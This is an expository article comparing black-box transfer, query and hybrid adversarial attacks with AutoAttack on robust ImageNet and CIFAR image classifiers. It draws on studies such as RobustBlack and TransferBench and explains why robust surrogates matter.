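An attacker who sees only labels can adapt too. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) query the defence to label training images, train a surrogate on those labels, and transfer adversarial images from the surrogate to the defence. They chose this attack because a defence can stop score-based attacks by altering its scores, and can stop label-only searches with randomness or slight input noise. The transfer attack never compares two nearly identical queries, so neither method directly interferes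 with it. Seven of the nine defences they tested improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

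## 2025 to 2026: black-box attacks on the strongest robust image models

Most comparisons of black-box and gradient attacks have used small images or networks from 2020 or earlier. Robust ImageNet classifiers have since grown to hundreds of millions of weights, and designers of black-box attacks have seldom tested their attacks on them. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024; revised February 2026) tested 14 black-box attacks on nine robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench. On every network, AutoAttack found far more errors than any of the 14.

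Djilani and colleagues chose robust targets because the usual evidence about transfer comes from weak ones. They reviewed the experiments behind ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer and found that most used undefended networks, one-step adversarial training or very large perturbations.

### Fourteen attacks on nine networks

The tests used RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet validation images and an L-infinity radius of 4/255. Ten of the attacks are pure transfer attacks. Each runs a variant of PGD on a surrogate, a WideResNet-50-2 with ordinary training, and tries to keep the changes from fitting that network's quirks. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the steps, DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and GHOST randomly rescales the surrogate's internal connections at every step. LGV trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate, saves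 40 sets of weights along the way, and attacks those.

Square Attack and SignFlip use only queries. Square Attack uses the model's scores, while SignFlip uses only the predicted label. SignFlip starts from a misclassified image, then repeatedly shrinks the perturbation a little and flips the signs of a few of its entries at random. The remaining two attacks, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogate models with queries.

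Standard networks fell easily. LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA on 89.6% and BASES on 81.1%. On a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training, none of the three reached 4%. The Square Attack's success rate fell from 79.04% to 16.06%. (The 79% is less certain than the 16%, since Djilani and colleagues also give 79% for the Square Attack at a radius of 16/255 with twice the queries.)

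The next table compares the black-box success rates with AutoAttack's on seven of the robust networks. The first three had plain adversarial training. The other four also had extensive pre-training, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging.

| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | Best of ten transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.36% | 2.27% |
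| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.83% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.35% | 2.78% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% | 1.38% | 1.04% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 1.14% | 0.96% | 0.91% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.47% | 1.16% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% | 1.14% |

These rates apparently leave out images the network misclassified before any attack, so a rate and the corresponding robust accuracy don't add up to 100%. Swin-L, for example, has 59.56% robust accuracy.

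The Square Attack was by far the strongest black-box attack, succeeding 32% to 41% as often as AutoAttack. SignFlip, TREMBA, BASES and the transfer attacks all stayed under 5% on the ResNet-50 and under 2% on Swin-L.

The Square Attack alone could hardly have beaten AutoAttack, because AutoAttack includes it and allows it five times as many queries. So the table can't show whether random search finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss. It does show that testing with a black-box attack alone can badly overstate robustness, since SignFlip would have missed about nine in ten of the errors that AutoAttack finds on the ResNet-50.

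Networks that resisted AutoAttack better mostly resisted black-box attacks better too, which Djilani and colleagues take as support for using AutoAttack as a proxy for black-box robustness. The relationship disappears among the strongest networks. Going from ConvNeXt-B to the larger ConvNeXt-L lowered AutoAttack's success rate by 2.1 points and the Square Attack's by 0.3. The other attacks' success rates barely changed because they were already about 1% and had little room to fall.

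### More steps, more queries, larger changes

When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the effort of the two hybrid attacks on the robust ResNet-50, both success rates stayed below 6%. TREMBA rose from 3.56% to 5.24%, using roughly 16,000 queries per image instead of 4,000. BASES fell slightly, from 2.83% to 2.56%, but its extra effort went into more gradient steps on the surrogates, so we can infer little from it about the effect of extra queries.

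Djilani and colleagues tested longer runs mainly at a radius of 16/255, four times the leaderboard's. On the robust ResNet-50, five times as many gradient steps raised the success rate from 10.5% to 12.7% for MI-FGSM and from 15.2% to 16.4% for LGV. Doubling the queries raised it from 13.8% to 14.1% for BASES and from 32.7% to 37.8% for TREMBA. They call the effect of extra queries negligible, which is fair for BASES but not for TREMBA, whose success rate rose by nearly a sixth. Success at 16/255 doesn't show whether PGD misses adversarial examples inside the 4/255 ball.

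The query budget matters most for the Square Attack, which had only 1,000 queries per image at 4/255. Its first squares covered 80% of the photograph, which makes them about 200 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide. With the published schedule scaled down to 1,000 queries, the squares are still about 13 pixels wide when the queries run out, so the search never adjusts finer detail. A longer run would surely have found more errors, but it would have needed many more to match the gradient attacks. In 2020, the Square Attack with 5,000 queries still left a PGD-trained ImageNet network with 19 points more accuracy than the best gradient attack did.

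### How a hybrid attack uses its queries

A pure transfer attack gets nothing back from the target, and a pure query attack starts with no idea of which changes are promising. Hybrid attacks use surrogates to narrow the search and queries to steer it. BASES, which comes from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), works like this in the tests of Djilani and colleagues:

1. Take ten surrogates and give each a weight, $w_1,\dots,w_{10}$.
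2. Run ten steps of PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. This uses their gradients and no queries.
3. Send the resulting image to the target and read off its loss.
4. Change a surrogate's weight slightly, make a new image, and keep the new weight if the target's loss went up.
5. Stop when the target errs, or after 20 weight updates.

In symbols, with $L_i$ for the loss of surrogate $i$ and $L$ for the target's loss, the attack looks for

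$$\max_{w}\; L\big(x+\delta(w),\,y\big),\qquad \delta(w)=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_i w_i\,L_i(x+\delta,\,y).$$

BASES needs only about 20 queries because its outer search adjusts ten numbers, the weights on its surrogate models, while the Square Attack has 150,528 pixel values to adjust. However, BASES can only reach images that some mixture of the surrogates would have produced. If no surrogate is sensitive to the direction in which the target is weak, no choice of weights will find that direction.

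TREMBA instead narrows the search with a generator network, trained on about 49,000 images to produce changes that fool the surrogates. For each new image, it adjusts the generator's short input code, using NES to estimate the gradient from the target model's scores. It has the same limit, because the generator learned only changes that worked on the surrogates.

### Why the surrogate has to be robust too

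A standard network relies partly on non-robust features, which are fine patterns that correlate with the correct label in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless because the training attack keeps reversing them, so a robust network learns to rely on features that take a larger change to alter. An attack on a standard surrogate uses its whole budget to change fine patterns that a robust target gives little weight.

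A small calculation shows how much this costs. Adversarially trained networks for photographs tend to be nearly linear close to each image, so suppose the target's margin has the fixed gradient $w$, and the surrogate's has the fixed gradient $v$. (This $w$ is unrelated to the weights in BASES.) A white-box attacker moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $w$ and lowers the margin by $D=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. A transfer attacker has to use the signs of $v$ instead. Let $a$ be the share of $\lVert w\rVert_1$ on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. Those pixel values lower the margin and the rest raise it, so the total drop is

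$$\varepsilon\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_j)=(2a-1)\,D .$$

If the gradients are unrelated, $a$ is about one half and the transfer attack has no effect. It achieves a tenth of the white-box drop at $a=0.55$ and half of it at $a=0.75$. The white-box attack easily breaks an image whose margin is $0.3D$, but a transfer attack breaks it only if $a$ is above 0.65.

Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogate and target networks on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard surrogates, even when the robust networks differed greatly in design and size.

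In a benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, improving the algorithm without changing the surrogate helped much less against an adversarially trained network than against an undefended one. All the attacks used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and changed 1,000 ImageNet images within the large radius of 16/255. On VGG-16, which is undefended, a plain iterative gradient attack produced a 36.5% error rate, and GRA, an attack that transfers much better, raised it to 84.6%. On an adversarially trained network, GRA raised the error rate from 39.7% to 49.7%. These rates include images the network gets wrong without any attack, which probably account for most of the 39.7%.

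Replacing the standard surrogate with a robust one helps more. Djilani and colleagues ran the same attacks from a standard WideResNet-101-2 and from an adversarially trained one, and added a robust Swin-B for attacks that need several surrogates. Each cell below gives the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones. The mixed network in the last column combines a robust network with a standard one.

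| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Swin-L | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% | 2.0% → 7.6% |
| GHOST | 49.4% → 18.0% | 1.1% → 14.2% | 0.5% → 8.2% | 1.7% → 6.7% |
| LGV | 87.4% → 81.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 1.6% | 2.6% → 4.9% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% → 67.5% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 1.3% → 4.4% | 2.9% → 5.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% → 17.9% | 2.4% → 12.0% | 1.3% → 12.6% | 4.8% → 11.8% |

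Averaged over 11 attacks, using robust surrogates lowered attack success by 35 points on the undefended network and raised it by about 6.5 points on the robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust therefore has to guess or try both kinds of surrogate. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

BASES made the most striking gain, from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L. That beat the Square Attack on this network but was less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. One of the robust surrogates BASES used was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target that the same researchers had trained in the same way. Few attackers would have a surrogate this similar, so 12.55% is closer to the best that transfer can do on Swin-L than to what an outsider should expect. On the robust ResNet-18, where no surrogate was as similar to the target, the best transfer attack reached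 14.4%, compared with 20.6% for the Square Attack and 50.5% for AutoAttack.

LGV hardly gained at all, and the reason supports the explanation about features. LGV trains its surrogate further on ordinary images at a high learning rate, which turned the robust surrogate back into something like a standard one. Djilani and colleagues measured ten of the networks LGV collected from the robust surrogate, and all had 0% robust accuracy. Ten networks from GHOST, which changes the surrogate without retraining it, averaged 51.5%. LGV still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images.

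### A defence that mixes two networks

The mixed network combines the outputs of a robust network and a standard one to keep more accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack fooled it on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate among the nine networks. But attacks built on standard surrogate networks fooled it about two to four times as often as they fooled Swin-L, and several succeeded more often on it than on the plain robust ResNet-50. BASES, for example, fooled the mixed network on 4.8% of images, the ResNet-50 on 2.8% and Swin-L on 1.3%.

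A simplified mixture shows how this happens. Suppose it averages the two networks' class probabilities, with 60% weight on the robust network and 40% on the standard one. An image transferred from a standard surrogate makes the standard network give probability 1 to a wrong class. If the robust network gives 0.8 to the correct class and 0.1 to that wrong class, the mixture gives them 0.48 and 0.46, so its answer is still correct. If the robust network gives 0.6 and 0.3, the mixture gives 0.36 and 0.58, so its answer is wrong even though the robust network alone would have been right. The mixture is correct only when the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong class by more than two thirds. The real defence combines the networks nonlinearly, in a way designed to limit such errors.

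The images the mixture loses this way are those on which its robust half was only slightly confident. AutoAttack can already break most of them by attacking the robust half directly, so losing them to transfer attacks doesn't change the network's AutoAttack rank. A purely robust network would still have classified them correctly under transfer attacks from a standard surrogate.

The table's results fit this account. With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM and GHOST did worse on the mixed network than on Swin-L, since the attacks no longer targeted the standard half. LGV, whose surrogate had lost its robustness, did three times better on the mixed network than on Swin-L. The strongest black-box attack on the mixed network, BASES with robust surrogates, broke 11.8% of images, less than half as many as AutoAttack. Testing with only transfer attacks would have ranked the mixed network below much weaker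 ones, while testing with only AutoAttack would not have shown that an attacker without access to the network could exploit its standard half.

### TransferBench and the value of refining with queries

Djilani and colleagues didn't run BASES with equal weights throughout, so their results can't show how much of its 12.55% came from steering by queries rather than from better surrogates. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) directly tested how much queries contribute to attacks that combine several surrogates. The benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust targets.

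The benchmark was designed to address three complaints about earlier evaluations: testers picked surrogates that resembled the target, chose targets without defences, and never checked whether the queries were needed. In some settings the surrogates come from the same family of designs as the target, in others they come from different families, and in others the target is robust. The benchmark also includes simple baselines to check whether queries help. One gives every surrogate the same weight and never adjusts anything. Another also keeps the weights fixed, but queries the target to see whether the current image already works.

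Brau and colleagues report that the published methods did worse than the baselines in every type of setting, and that attacking robust models is still an open problem. Reweighting the surrogates based on the target's outputs never beat weighting them equally. They also found that using queries only to check for success worked better than using them to refine the attack. Success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had, and attacks were much less effective when the surrogates came from a different family than the target.

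Checking for success along the way helps an attack because it turns one attempt into several. If each image the attack produced had a 2% chance of fooling the target, independently of the rest, at least one of 20 images would fool it about a third of the time, even without steering. Real attempts on the same picture are far from independent, so the gain is smaller, but comparing a method allowed 20 attempts with one allowed a single attempt still overstates the benefit of steering, because some of the successes come from repetition.

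Together with *RobustBlack*, this suggests that most of the rise in BASES's success on Swin-L came from its robust surrogates and little from its queries. This is an inference, because the two studies use different sets of networks, and running BASES with fixed equal weights on Swin-L would settle it. If so, a hybrid attack like BASES is mostly a transfer attack with a more reliable way of detecting success, and when it does worse than AutoAttack, its queries add little independent evidence that the network is robust.

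### The hunt for one more image

The overlap between attacks matters more than any of these totals. In *Less Is More* (July 2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four components in order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the running total after each one. They attacked three strong adversarially trained networks from RobustBench (a WideResNet, a smaller convolutional network and a vision transformer) under the L-infinity and L2 norms with four combinations of settings, for 24 runs in all.

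Across the 24 runs, the Square Attack broke only one image that the three gradient attacks had not. On the WideResNet, under L-infinity changes, the two APGD attacks found all 322 errors in an average of 1,440 passes through the network per image. Adding FAB and the Square Attack raised the average to 6,683 passes and quadrupled the running time, but found no more errors.

With no new errors found in 1,000 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 images in the full test set. The Square Attack added at most 24 images on Mądry and colleagues' network in 2020, so the newer result doesn't show that random search has become less useful.

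Melis and colleagues' fourth network was a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence depends on masked gradients. After three gradient attacks, the Square Attack raised the number of errors from 756 to 865 in 1,000.

RobustBench invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, so its column of lowest known accuracies is the most direct public record of black-box wins. In the April 2026 copy for CIFAR-10, the lowest known accuracy for 82 of the 98 defended networks is the one AutoAttack found, including 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The other 16 have lower figures, but none of them is an ordinary PGD-trained network that lost accuracy to a gradient-free or transfer attack. The CIFAR-100 board lists 38 networks, four of them with lower figures than AutoAttack's. Those four figures came from the targeted attack MALT, APGD with an approximate gradient, and an adaptive form of AutoAttack, so there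 is no black-box win there either.

The lack of recorded wins is limited evidence, because a win can be recorded only if someone tries the attack. Researchers have strong reasons to attack a new defence at the top of the leaderboard, but few reasons to run millions of queries against an older network in the middle. AutoAttack's figure already includes any successes the Square Attack had in its 5,000 queries, so the column can only show wins by longer or different black-box attacks.

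The two CIFAR-10 networks that did lose accuracy to black-box attacks were k-Winners-Take-All and one with a differential-equation block. The second is the clearest example of surrogate alignment on the RobustBench leaderboard. The attackers' surrogate was the robust network underneath the block, which RobustBench lists separately at 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the block seemed to add almost five points of robust accuracy, but the transferred images showed that the network was more than two points worse with the block than without it.
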